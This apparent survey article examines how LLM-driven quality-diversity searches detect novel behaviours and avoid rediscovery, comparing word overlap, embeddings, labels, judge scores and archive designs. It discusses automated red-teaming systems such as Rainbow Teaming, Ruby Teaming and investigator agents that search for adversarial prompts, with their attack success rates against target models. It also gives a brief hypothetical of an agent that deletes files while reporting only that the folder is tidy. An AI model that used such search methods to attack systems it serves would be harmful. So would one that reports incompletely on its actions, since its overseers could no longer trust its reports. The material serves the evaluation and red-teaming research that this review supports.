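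The search picks an approach that has no stored solution yet and gives the model the question, the name of the approach and a correct solution, preferably one that uses a different approach. Only solutions that pass an automatic check enter the archive. After the search, a selection of the archived solutions is added to the training data, each paired with its original question.

*EliteReplay* also counts how often the search has tried each approach to a question and favours those with the fewest attempts. This addresses a weakness of Rainbow Teaming, which favours cells with low fitness and so keeps trying cells that the model cannot fill throughout the run. The count does not help when the model is given a new approach but falls back on a familiar one. The resulting solution can at most replace the elite in a cell that was already full, so the attempt adds no coverage.

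## How does the search decide that a behaviour is new?

The search can detect that a model has repeated a familiar approach only by comparing the result with what is already in the archive. The comparison depends on what each signature records and how the search measures the difference between two signatures. A poor choice of either can make the search count a repeat as new or miss a new behaviour.

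### Prompts, outputs and whole conversations

A signature can record the prompt, the target model's output, or the whole conversation together with its effects. Prompts need the least computation, because the search can discard a repeated prompt before it calls the target model, but they are a poor guide to behaviour. A search that compares prompts would count "What is 12 times 12?" and "How many eggs are in a gross?" as two behaviours because they share no words, although a competent model answers 144 to both. It might also reject "Is 97 a prime number?" as a near-copy of "Is 91 a prime number?", even though the answers differ, since 97 is prime and 91 is 7 times 13.

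Recording the output avoids both mistakes, but someone still has to choose which part of the output to compare. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), which rewards novelty during training, compares only the reasoning in each response. Two responses that reach the answer 144 through different reasoning can then count as different, even though they would share a signature made from final answers.

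Sometimes a model's output doesn't show an important difference in what the model did. Suppose a user asks a model that can operate a computer to tidy a folder. In one run it moves the old files to a subfolder, in another it deletes them, and both times it replies that the folder is now tidy. To distinguish the two runs, the signature must cover the model's actions or the state of the folder afterwards. Such records are long and contain incidental details, such as the order in which the model opened the files, that can make equivalent runs look different.

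### Word overlap

The simplest comparison counts shared words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of words in two texts, their Jaccard similarity is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in the two together:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A candidate counts as new if its overlap with every stored text stays below a threshold. Measuring overlap by counting shared runs of several words, called n-grams, partly accounts for word order. Rainbow Teaming filters out near-copies in a similar way. *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026) uses a language model to design neural networks and checks each design against all those accepted earlier in the same round of sampling. It stores a MinHash fingerprint of each accepted design, a short code that allows a quick estimate of the Jaccard similarity between two designs.

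Word counts can also measure how varied a whole collection is. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) gives a common formula, which divides the number of different n-grams by the total number and adds up the results for each length *n*. For single words, ten copies of an answer made of five different words score 5/50, or 0.1, while ten answers with no repeated words among them would score 1.

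Comparing word overlap makes a paraphrase look like a new behaviour and misses small changes with large consequences, such as adding the word "not". *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that measures based on wording judged diversity well when the texts were good, but their accuracy could fall below 40% when the texts were poor. On average, all the measures it tested, including those based on meaning, gave poor texts higher diversity scores than good ones. This is a problem for a search that rewards novelty, since garbled text resembles little else in the archive.

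### Distance between embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual comparison between two vectors *u* and *v* is their cosine similarity:

$$\operatorname{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

An embedding model turns each output into a vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance, which the novelty score can average over an output's nearest neighbours. A good embedding model should place "12 times 12 is 144" and "the product is one hundred and forty-four" close together, even though they share only the word "is".

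An embedding mixes together the many ways in which texts can resemble each other. A right and a wrong date for the same event will probably be closer together than two wrong dates for unrelated events, because the first pair shares a topic. A team that wants different kinds of error would then collect different topics instead. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* adds that the dimensions of an embedding have no readable meaning and that there are millions of embedding models to choose from.

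Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested how much the choice of embedding model matters. They assembled sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and varied one thing at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how far apart the topics were. They checked whether 21 measures of diversity put the sets in the right order. With an embedding model trained on writing style, the measures could not detect diversity of meaning. Results also varied among models trained on meaning. The most popular measure, the mean distance between all pairs of texts, was weak at detecting both the number of topics and their evenness with one model, reasonable at both with another, and strong on evenness but weak on the number of topics with a third.

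Su and colleagues advise against using the mean pairwise distance at all. One measure they recommend for detecting the number of topics is the Chamfer distance, which averages each text's distance to its nearest neighbour. Novelty search already uses a similar measure when *k* = 1. But they tested how well these measures rank whole collections, so their results do not show how often a search would misjudge a single candidate.

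Rescaling can also give a high novelty score to a response that isn't new. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* rescales the novelty scores within each group of responses so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Even in a group of twenty almost identical responses, one will score about 1.

### Fixed labels

With fixed labels, a candidate is new if no stored candidate has the same label or combination of labels. Suppose the team's archive holds the answer "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899", which is ten years too late, and two more answers arrive. The team tries two rules. Under the first, an answer is new if its Jaccard similarity to the stored answer is below 0.5, and under the second, it is new if the archive doesn't have its label.

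| New answer | Shared words | Jaccard similarity | Under word overlap | Label | Under labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shakespeare died in 1626" | 1 of 10 | 0.10 | New | Wrong date | Known |
| "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889" | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | Known | Correct | Not the same behaviour |

Shakespeare died in 1616, so the first new answer is another wrong date. It counts as new under word overlap because it is about something else, but as known under the labels because it is the same kind of error. The second new answer is correct, but it counts as a copy of the error under word overlap. The labels work better for both answers because the team is looking for different kinds of error.

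The labels would work less well if the model gave wrong dates for two different reasons, such as misremembering a date and copying a wrong one from the question. Both would be labelled "wrong date", so the search would store one and treat the other as already known.

Adding more labels separates such cases, but in a grid with many dimensions almost every candidate gets its own cell. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes each story by eight attributes, including genre, setting, tone and resolution. It avoids this problem by measuring how varied the stories are on each attribute separately and averaging the eight results.

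### Vectors of judge scores

A judge can also give each output several scores, which together form a vector. For *m* scores, the distance between outputs *a* and *b* is

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) uses a rubric of this kind to score research ideas from 0 to 3 on originality, addressing a gap in existing work and not being obvious, then adds up the scores to rank the ideas. Keeping the three scores separate would be better for an archive, because (3, 0, 3) and (2, 2, 2) both add up to 6 but describe quite different ideas, with a Euclidean distance of about 2.4 between them.

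Unlike labels, vectors of scores can record differences of degree. But noise in the scores looks like novelty. If the judge scores the same answer (6, 6, 6) on one occasion and (7, 7, 7) on another, the two vectors are about 1.7 apart even though the answer hasn't changed. The scores also capture only what the rubric covers. If the team's judge scores confidence and seriousness, an invented reference and a wrong date can both get (8, 5), and the search would treat them as one behaviour.

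### Combining several descriptors

Since embeddings and labels miss different things, a search can use both. QD-LLM, the system in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, searches for programs and stories with a two-part signature. The semantic part is an embedding compressed to two numbers. For programs, the explicit part consists of the length, a measure of how much the code branches, and a label for the style: loops, recursion, functional programming or use of a library. For stories it consists of sentiment, formality and readability. The combined distance weights the two parts:

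$$d^2=\alpha\,d_{\text{sem}}^2+(1-\alpha)\,d_{\text{exp}}^2,\qquad \alpha=0.6$$

On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the paper compares this combined descriptor with each of its parts, averaging over 30 runs.

| Descriptor | QD-score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 26.3 | 0.41 |
| Semantic part only | 21.4 | 0.34 |
| Explicit part only | 19.2 | 0.31 |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the losses from removing each part, but the table is clear.) These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because changing the descriptor changes the cells. The paper does not say whether all three archives were sorted into the same cells before scoring. If the combined cells were used for all three, only the full version was scored on the cells that had guided its search. If each version had its own cells, the coverage figures describe different spaces and cannot be compared.

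Errors in the style labels can also make a program look new when it isn't. The labeller was right on 93.5% of 200 test cases, so roughly one program in fifteen gets the wrong style and may end up in the wrong cell.

Even correct labels may separate programs that do the same thing. One QD-LLM archive has four programs in four cells that all find the elements shared by two lists. One uses sets, one recursion, one a filter and one a counting tool from a library. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 2], the recursive program and the filter return 1, 1, 2, while the other two return 1, 2. Judged by their output, the four programs show two behaviours on this input and only one on lists without repeated elements.

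### Comparing what programs do

Comparing only results can also miss differences, because two programs may reach the same result in different ways. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) therefore presents BehaveSim, a measure that compares the steps programs take. BehaveSim records each intermediate solution, such as the partial route after each step of a program that plans a tour of several cities. The recorded solutions form a sequence *X* for one program and *Y* for another.

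BehaveSim then aligns the two sequences by dynamic time warping (DTW), a procedure that keeps the steps in order but can match one step to several in the other sequence. It finds the alignment with the smallest total distance between matched steps and converts this total into a similarity:

$$\operatorname{Sim}(X,Y)=1-\frac{\operatorname{DTW}(X,Y)}{\min(|X|,|Y|)}$$

BehaveSim gives two programs a similarity of 1 if one passes through the values 0, 0.5, 1 and the other through 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, because every step has an exact match even though the second program takes longer. A program that passes through 0, 1, 1 has no exact match for the 0.5, so its distance from the first program is 0.5 and their similarity is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. BehaveSim averages these similarities over different problems and starting points.

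Zhang and Lu compared it with other measures on 30 pairs of programs. The table gives average similarities, with ROUGE as the measure of word overlap and Jina as the embedding model.

| Type of pair | Example | ROUGE | Jina | Same results | BehaveSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar code and results, different steps | Matrix multiplication with the loops in another order | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
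| Similar code, different steps and results | Going to the nearest or the farthest city next | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Different code, same steps and results | Bubble sort with a loop or with recursion | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Different code and steps, same results | Quicksort and bubble sort | 0.47 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Going to the nearest city and going to the farthest are opposite strategies, but the two programs differ only in one function name, and both code-based measures treat them as nearly identical. Only BehaveSim rates every type of pair with the same steps as more similar than the types with different steps. But it gave 0.90 to one pair of bin-packing programs whose settings differed enough to change the results. Zhang and Lu chose the pairs to illustrate these distinctions, so the table shows what each measure responds to, and a real search might contain far fewer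 difficult pairs.

The researchers also used BehaveSim in two systems that search for algorithms with a language model. One was FunSearch, which keeps its programs in separate groups. The modified version puts each new program into the group whose members behave most like it. On the city-tour problem, the average gap between the best program's route and the best known route fell from 25.2% to 17.4%. With the other system, EoH, the gap fell from 18.9% to 16.6%, but its results varied a lot, and each figure comes from only three runs. The modified FunSearch also combined programs from different groups, which helped in a separate test, so BehaveSim may not account for the whole gain.

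The same approach might work for whole conversations, with each turn as a step, but it needs a way to measure the distance between steps. Zhang and Lu compare partial routes by counting the edits needed to change one into the other. Conversation turns have no such obvious distance, so one would have to compare their word overlap, embeddings, labels or scores.

### Setting the threshold

Most of these comparisons return a degree of similarity, so the search needs a threshold below which a candidate counts as new. A lower threshold is stricter because a candidate must be less like everything in the archive. Suppose the team's search produces 60 answers that cover two kinds of error, with five separate errors of each kind and six wordings of each error. The similarity is 0.9 between wordings of the same error, 0.7 between errors of the same kind and 0.4 between the two kinds.

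| New if every similarity is below | Answers stored | What the archive holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | Every wording |
| 0.80 | 10 | One wording of each error |
| 0.50 | 2 | One error of each kind |

The loosest threshold fills the archive with paraphrases, which also affects where the search goes next. If the search picks parents uniformly from the stored answers, it will choose an error stored in thirty wordings thirty times as often as an error stored once. The strictest threshold discards eight of the ten errors, along with any new behaviours that mutating them might have produced.

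Here 0.80 is clearly the right threshold for collecting separate errors, but only because the similarities fall into neat groups, which in practice overlap. A heavily reworded version of one error might have a similarity of 0.75 to the original, while two different errors about the same event have 0.85, so no single threshold would classify both pairs correctly.

The order in which answers arrive also affects how many enter the archive. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and answer *Q* has a similarity of 0.85 to both *P* and *R*, which have a similarity of 0.70 to each other. If *P* arrives first, the search stores *P* and *R* but rejects *Q*. If *Q* arrives first, the search stores only *Q*.

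Thresholds can also control when an archive gets new cells. QD-LLM uses centroid cells and adds a centroid when an output lies farther than a distance τ from all existing ones, as long as the archive is below its maximum size. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* sets τ so that 90% of the distances between pairs of centroids are smaller. (In the published pseudocode, the output that creates a new cell still competes for the old one, presumably by mistake.)

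This rule sets a high bar for creating a new cell. With eleven centroids at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, τ is about 8. An output at 15 is well outside the archive's range, but it is only 5 away from the last centroid, so it goes into that centroid's cell. The semantic part of the signature may make new cells even rarer, because the procedure that compresses the embeddings learns its map from 1,000 reference texts and then keeps it fixed. Such maps tend to place unfamiliar texts near the reference texts they most resemble.

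### Asking a language model

The last option is to show a language model the candidate and some stored entries and ask it whether the candidate is new. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) does this for recommendations. The system picks an item from a fixed pool, such as a company that Disney might buy, and a language model writes a reason for choosing it. The item and reason together form one candidate.

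QD-Rec uses embeddings to find the three stored entries most similar to the candidate, and then a judge decides, yes or no, whether the candidate is new. If yes, it enters the archive immediately. If no, the judge compares it with its nearest neighbour, without labels showing which is the newcomer, and the better one stays. The main decision needs no numerical threshold, although a similarity limit removes near-copies when several candidates arrive at once.

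A language model judge can detect the same reasoning in different words, or a single changed word that reverses the meaning. But it can only detect a repeat if it is given the earlier entry. If the embeddings don't place that entry among the three nearest to the candidate, the judge may correctly classify the candidate as different from all three, and the archive gains a duplicate.

The verdict can also depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid et al., 2026) tested six language models as judges of research ideas. In one test, the judge had to say which of two ideas was novel, one from a highly rated conference paper whose originality no reviewer had disputed and the other from an older language model. One version of the instructions mentioned that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and a second version left this out.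 GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts under the two versions on 55.8% of the pairs. Each verdict combined six calls, three with the ideas in each order, so random variation between calls is unlikely to explain the differences.

Sternlicht and colleagues also gave the judges related papers, much as QD-Rec supplies the nearest entries. They examined ten cases in which this had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge first agreed with the reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel, but dismissed it as a mere combination after reading separate papers on each concept. In another, the judge first recognised a combination of known parts, but then called it novel because the supplied papers did not contain it. The second effect is partly desirable for an archive, where a behaviour only has to be new to the archive. The first would lead a search to reject new combinations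 of behaviours it has already found. QD-Rec's judge may be more consistent because its question is narrower than whether an idea is new to science, but these results are a reason to test it with several wordings.

Language models may also judge the diversity of low-quality text differently from the formulas. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) asked a model to rate the diversity of small sets of responses and found that, on several of the rating scales, the model often rated poor text as less diverse. Word counts and embeddings tend to overestimate the diversity of such text.

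### When the archive grows but its diversity does not

Ishida and colleagues ran QD-Rec for 1,000 evaluations in each of eight settings, covering companies, customers, research papers and children's books. The archive kept growing throughout, but its diversity, measured as the mean pairwise distance between embeddings, changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. They think this is probably because the judge compares each candidate only with its neighbours. It can keep admitting distinct reasons from a region the archive already spans, which adds entries without increasing the average distance between them.

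The flat curve does not show whether the later entries were repeats or real discoveries. Mean pairwise distance mostly reflects how widely the collection is spread. If every entry were equally far from every other, it would be the same with 100 entries as with 700. Su and colleagues advise against using this measure.

The final archives give some further evidence. Ishida and colleagues also divided a two-dimensional map of the embeddings into 625 cells. With Disney as the buyer, the full system ended with 214 entries in 26% of the cells, while a simpler version that used the same novelty check but chose companies at random ended with 85 entries in 12%. The full system's diversity was only slightly higher, at 0.352 compared with 0.330, although it covered about twice as much of the map. For one researcher's reading list, the full system stored 730 papers and the simpler one 578, but their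 coverage was almost the same, at 44% and 43%, because the extra papers mostly shared cells with others.

The result is also harder to interpret because each entry's signature includes the item as well as the reason. Ishida and colleagues wanted different reasons, but a familiar reason attached to a new company could count as new, and no final QD-Rec archive contained the same item twice. Telling new reasons from new companies would require a signature made from the reason alone.

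The diversity values also depend on the embedding model. Ishida and colleagues repeated one run per domain with a different embedding model, and QD-Rec's diversity for Disney was 0.518. The average with the original embeddings was 0.318 when the same model wrote the reasons. The new embeddings were more spread out. A similarity threshold chosen for one embedding model would therefore admit a different set of candidates with another, even if the target model's behaviour had not changed.

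## How does an archive prevent rediscovery, and when does it fail?

Once a search can detect that a candidate resembles a stored one, it can reject the candidate, lower its score, or make it compete with the stored one. It can also try to prevent repeats by showing stored candidates to the model that proposes new ones, or by training that model to avoid them. Catching a repeat before calling the target model takes much less compute than catching it afterwards.

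Each iteration of Rainbow Teaming makes two calls to the mutator, one to the target model and four to the judge. The filter against near-copies runs after the mutator's calls, so rejecting a candidate saves the other five. A novelty score computed from the target model's output can save at most the four judge calls, because the target must be called first.

| Mechanism | When it acts | What a repeat has cost by then |
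|---|---|---|
| Showing past finds to the proposing model | Before the candidate exists | Nothing, if it works |
| Penalising earlier finds during training | Before the candidate exists | Nothing per candidate, but each round of training needs many calls |
| Rejecting near-copies of stored prompts | After mutation | The mutator's calls |
| Lowering the novelty score near stored outputs | After the target model answers | The mutator's and target model's calls |
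| Making newcomers beat an elite | After the judge has scored the answer | All the calls |

The checks that take little compute run before the model has produced any output, so they can only use the prompt. Prompts are a poor guide to behaviour, as the example of the two questions with the answer 144 showed.

### Why one stored copy may not be enough

The novelty score should be low near stored entries, but the usual formula, the mean distance to the *k* nearest neighbours, can keep it high until the archive holds several copies of a behaviour. Suppose behaviours lie on a line, the archive holds 1, 2, 2.5 and 9, and *k* is 2. A candidate at 6 is 3 away from the entry at 9 and 3.5 away from the one at 2.5, so it scores 3.25 and the search stores it. A second candidate at 6 still scores 1.5, the mean of 0 and 3. The score at 6 drops to 0 only once the archive holds two copies.

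| Candidate | Archive at the time | Two nearest distances | Score with *k* = 2 | Score with *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1, 2, 2.5, 9 | 3 and 3.5 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 6.1 | 1, 2, 2.5, 6, 9 | 0.1 and 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 7.5 | 1, 2, 2.5, 6, 9 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6.05 | 1, 2, 2.5, 6, 6.1, 9 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The near-copy at 6.1 still scores 1.5, because the formula averages its distance of 0.1 from 6 with its distance of 2.9 from 9. Every position from 6 to 9 gets the same score, including an exact copy of 6 and a candidate at 7.5, in the middle of the empty stretch. A third version, at 6.05, scores 0.05, but only after the archive holds both 6 and 6.1.

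With larger values of *k*, the archive must hold more copies of a behaviour before another copy gets a low novelty score. At the usual *k* = 15, one stored copy in a sparse region lowers the next copy's score by only about a fifteenth. This did little harm in Gomes and colleagues' maze experiments, where a wasted evaluation was just a short simulation.

With *k* = 1, the near-copy at 6.1 would have scored 0.1 straight away, but the score would then depend on a single entry. If the judge misread an earlier answer and the archive wrongly recorded it at 6, the first real behaviour at 6.1 would look like a repeat. A search can partly avoid both problems by rejecting any candidate very close to its nearest entry and ranking the rest by their distance to several entries.

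### Making newcomers beat an elite

In MAP-Elites, copies of one behaviour cannot fill the archive, because they compete for the same cell. But they compete only at the end of the iteration, so the mutator can keep producing the same behaviour. If nine out of ten rewritten questions elicit an invented reference, the team runs nine full evaluations for every one that might fill a different cell. If one of those nine scores slightly higher than the current elite, the QD-score rises even though no new cell has been filled.

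### Showing past finds to the model that proposes candidates

A language model can read earlier candidates before it writes a new one. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, use this to map what a target model can and cannot do. One language model, which they call the scientist, proposes tasks for the target model. Each entry in the archive is a short Python program that contains two versions of a task, the instructions and a scoring function. This function either checks the answer directly or asks GPT-4o to judge it. The archive starts with trivial tasks such as repeating a greeting, and each generation then goes through five steps:

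1. The scientist receives the code of an earlier task that the target model solved, along with summaries of other tasks, and proposes a new one.
2. It revises its draft over up to five rounds. The program tries the draft on the target model and returns the result, so that the scientist can fix mistakes and adjust the difficulty.
3. The program computes an embedding from a short description of the task and retrieves the five most similar tasks in the archive. The description includes the capability that the task measures and whether the target model succeeded.
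4. GPT-4o compares the new task with those five and decides, yes or no, whether it is "interestingly new". If not, the program discards it.
5. The target model attempts the accepted task five times. It needs a success rate of 60% for the archive to record a success.

When the filter in step 4 rejects a task, it saves only the repeated test at the end, because the target model has already attempted the drafts in step 2.

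With GPT-4o as both scientist and target model, 5,000 generations produced 1,330 stored tasks. A clustering algorithm sorted them into 25 groups, ranging from logic puzzles to contract drafting. The run cost about $450, or 34 cents per stored task. GPT-4o solved a long logic puzzle but failed some surprisingly basic tasks. When asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it answered 10 instead of 12.

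At the end of the run, about 20% of new proposals still passed the filter. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the search had not exhausted GPT-4o's capabilities, but it could also mean that the filter accepts variations on old tasks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, the archive grew to 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. Nine of these groups, containing 633 tasks in total, have "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired linguistics, music, storytelling and art. GPT-4o's success rate in these nine groups ranged from 75% to 97%. Someone mapping topics may count these groups as separate finds, but a team looking for different kinds of failure would learn little from another competent answer about a new blend of subjects.

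Comparing each task with only five neighbours may explain part of this. Once the archive has hundreds of similar tasks, a proposed task can differ from its five nearest neighbours and still add nothing to what the similar tasks have already shown. Human raters found 92.2% of the tasks from the GPT-4o run clear and valid, but they assessed each task individually, so their ratings do not measure how many were repeats.

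The earlier *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) added a similar memory to Rainbow Teaming, a search for adversarial prompts. Each cell stores its last three winning prompts, each with a critique written by a language model, and the mutator reads these before writing another prompt for that cell. Against Llama 2-chat 7B, the attack success rate reached 74%, compared with 54% in the paper's own run of Rainbow Teaming. After 1,000 iterations, the success rate was 62% with two stored prompts, 65% with three and 49% with four, so a longer memory was not always better.

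These results provide little evidence about rediscovery. A higher success rate does not mean fewer repeats, and the baseline had neither the memory nor the critiques, so it is unclear which of them helped. Toh and colleagues also could not reproduce the original Rainbow Teaming results, which they attribute mainly to using a much smaller mutator.

### When the memory encourages repetition

Showing a model its earlier attempts can also backfire, because language models tend to copy text from their context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied this in agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools. When a call fails, the program running the model usually adds the call and its error message to the transcript and asks the model to continue. Gumaan tested six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) on calls to simulated office tools, and some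 of them also on repairing Python programs.

In the office tests, Gumaan measured the probability that models gave the failed call relative to three alternatives, one of them correct. This averaged 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 after the failure was recorded in the transcript. Most of the increase remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, and Gumaan attributes 83% of the effect to the mere presence of the call's text. Instructing the models not to repeat failed calls made no measurable difference.

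Gumaan then let one model with half a billion parameters work freely on 24 tasks.

| What happens after a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript keeps the call and error message | 31% | 42% |
| Same, plus an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 58% |
| Transcript drops the failed step | 80% | 33% |
| Transcript describes the failure without quoting the call | 16% | 33% |
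| Transcript keeps everything, and the program bans exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

With so few tasks, only dropping the failed step and banning exact repeats had a clear effect on repetition. The instruction did not clearly reduce repetition but did raise the share of tasks solved, for reasons Gumaan leaves open. Dropping the failed step did so badly because it left the context the same as before, and the model, which always chose the most probable next token, wrote the same call again. Random sampling would have weakened this effect, but the result still shows why forgetting a find does not prevent a model from making it again.

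The ban blocked the last token of any call that had already failed. Gumaan concludes that the model then wrote genuinely different calls, because repetition fell by the same amount when the count ignored spacing and argument order. But a call repeated with one needless extra argument would still count as different. The ban prevented repeats, but the alternatives were no more useful, since the model solved no more tasks than before.

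These models were very small, and within each family the larger ones copied less. Gumaan warns against extrapolating the trend to much larger models, the kind usually used to propose candidates in a search. An easy precaution is to summarise most past finds for the proposing model instead of showing it their full text, as Automated Capability Discovery does.

### Penalising earlier finds during training

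A proposing model can learn to avoid past finds through training, instead of reading them in its context. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model, called an investigator, to write prompts that produce a specified response from the target model. The investigator first trains on pairs of prompts and responses, learning to guess which prompt led to a given response. It then writes several prompts for each response, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour those that make the response more likely.

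This made the investigator more successful, but it often settled on one way of writing prompts. Li and colleagues therefore train a series of investigators, each starting from the same initial model. Their procedure is a variant of Frank-Wolfe, an older optimisation method that builds up a weighted mix by adding one component at a time. In round *i*, the reward for a prompt *x* that should produce the response *y* is

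$$r_i(x,y)=\log p_m(y\mid x)-\lambda\,\log p^{(i-1)}(x\mid y)$$

The first term is high if the target model is likely to give the response. The second contains the probability that investigators from earlier rounds would write this prompt, and λ sets how much that probability counts. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the investigator is choosing between two prompts. Prompt A has a log-probability of −0.5 for producing the response and −5 for coming from an earlier investigator, so its reward is −0.5 + 2.5 = 2.0. Prompt B is less likely to produce the response, at −1.5, but earlier investigators are also less likely to write it, at −9. Its reward is −1.5 + 4.5 = 3.0, so the new investigator learns to prefer B.

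Gibberish would get an even larger bonus, since earlier investigators would almost never write it. A separate training term prevents gibberish by keeping the prompts close to ordinary language.

Li and colleagues tested four rounds on responses that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model generated from ordinary web text. The scores are log-probabilities, so values closer to zero are better. Entropy measures how varied an investigator's prompts are.

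| Investigator | Average score | Best score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1, no penalty | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The combined entropy, 1.432, is exactly the mean of the four separate entropies. It reflects only the variety within each round, so it can't show whether the rounds found different prompts. It would be the same if two rounds had produced identical prompts. The best score is more informative because the combined investigators beat each individual round, which suggests that different rounds worked well for different responses.

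Simply trying more prompts can produce a similar benefit. In another experiment, the investigators tried to get the target model to state common misconceptions. Pooling 25 prompts from each of three rounds succeeded for 93% of the misconceptions, compared with 83.7% for round 1 alone. With only 25 prompts from the combined investigators, the figure was 85.2%, so most of the apparent gain came from having three times as many attempts.

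The experiment with adversarial prompts gives stronger evidence of variety. Its four rounds had attack success rates of 98%, 88%, 80% and 86%. Their combined entropy was 2.079, while no single round exceeded 0.551. The combined figure is too high to be a mean of the four, so the rounds probably produced different prompts.

The penalty can miss rewordings. Some investigators came to write prompts with hardly any variation, and Li and colleagues found that penalising the prompts these investigators would write was ineffective. The likely reason is that such an investigator gives even a slightly reworded prompt a very low probability, which lets it escape the penalty. Li and colleagues instead calculated the penalty from an earlier stage of each round's training, when the investigator's prompts were more varied. After the first few rounds, further rounds added little.

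The method also penalises repeated prompts and requires the desired response to be specified in advance. It can find several prompts that produce the same behaviour, but a team looking for unknown behaviours would need to penalise repeated outputs from the target model.

### How repeats get past the archive

The search misses some repeats because it has discarded the entry they would have matched. If the archive in the number-line example drops 6 to save space, the next candidate at 6 scores 3.25 again. MAP-Elites discards an entry whenever a fitter candidate replaces it in its cell. Suppose the cell for wrong dates holds a date that the target model misremembered, with a fitness of 0.60. A date that the model copied from a faulty question then scores 0.70 and replaces it. Later, another misremembered date scores 0.75 and replaces the copied one. The run records two improvements, although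 the second is a behaviour the search had already found.

Lehman and Stanley's maze searches worked well with an archive that overwrote its oldest entries, but revisiting a position whose entry had been overwritten used only one simulation, which took little compute. A language model search could keep a permanent list of signatures, which take up little space, separate from the candidates it uses as parents. It would then detect a repeated behaviour even after discarding the original example.

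Parallel lineages can also repeat each other's work. In one lineage, the search may find that asking about little-known people produces wrong dates. In another, which works on misattributed quotations, it then has to find separately that little-known people help there too. Ruby Teaming's memory cannot transfer this finding because each cell stores only its own prompts. A memory shared by all lineages, as in the search system EvoFlint, could make it available to both.

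Lu and colleagues ran three searches of 500 generations each with different random seeds, and the tasks ended up in much the same regions of a two-dimensional map. They see this as a sign that the method gives a stable picture of the target model. It also suggests that running several searches with separate archives mostly repeats the same discoveries. It is less clear how much effort separate lineages waste within a single search, since none of these experiments measures it.

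Rewordings are harder to stop, because any text-based filter can miss that two differently worded prompts lead to the same behaviour. Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming can also miss exact repeats, because they compare a prompt only with its parent. If the mutator turns prompt A into a very different prompt B, and then turns B back into A, both steps pass because the filter doesn't compare the new A with the earlier one.

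### Does blocking repeats improve the results?

Filters against repeats did not reliably help on the five optimisation tasks in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026). The researchers built 12 versions of a search in which a language model repeatedly improves earlier solutions. Each filter kept a new solution out of the current population if it was too similar to one already there.

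The similarity filters compared embeddings by cosine similarity, with a limit of 0.95 or the stricter 0.80. Two variants rejected a solution above the limit only if a judge also found no meaningful difference. The last filter removed only exact copies. The table gives the best score, averaged over the 12 versions. Higher is better throughout.

| Task | No filter | Limit 0.95 | Limit 0.80 | 0.95 with judge | 0.80 with judge | Exact copies |
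|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling | −91.94 | −95.79 | −91.68 | −95.93 | −94.82 | −93.93 |
| Cloud data transfer | 0.0098 | 0.0097 | 0.0097 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |
| Route through 100 cities | −1719 | −1777 | −1775 | −1744 | −1735 | −1721 |
| Packing circles in a square | 2.44 | 2.19 | 2.34 | 2.33 | 2.26 | 2.04 |
| Prompts for maths problems | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

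Most of these differences are within the margin of error. The clearest result is that both plain similarity limits produced longer routes than no filter. Systems designed to maintain a varied population did not consistently score higher either.

The filters also had only a modest effect on diversity. Average diversity rose from 0.02 to 0.06 in job scheduling but only from 0.095 to 0.100 in the city-route task, and it fell slightly for the maths prompts. The diversity measure was the mean pairwise distance between embeddings, which Su and colleagues advise against. So although the experiment shows that these filters did not reliably improve the best score, it is a weaker test of what a large increase in diversity would do.

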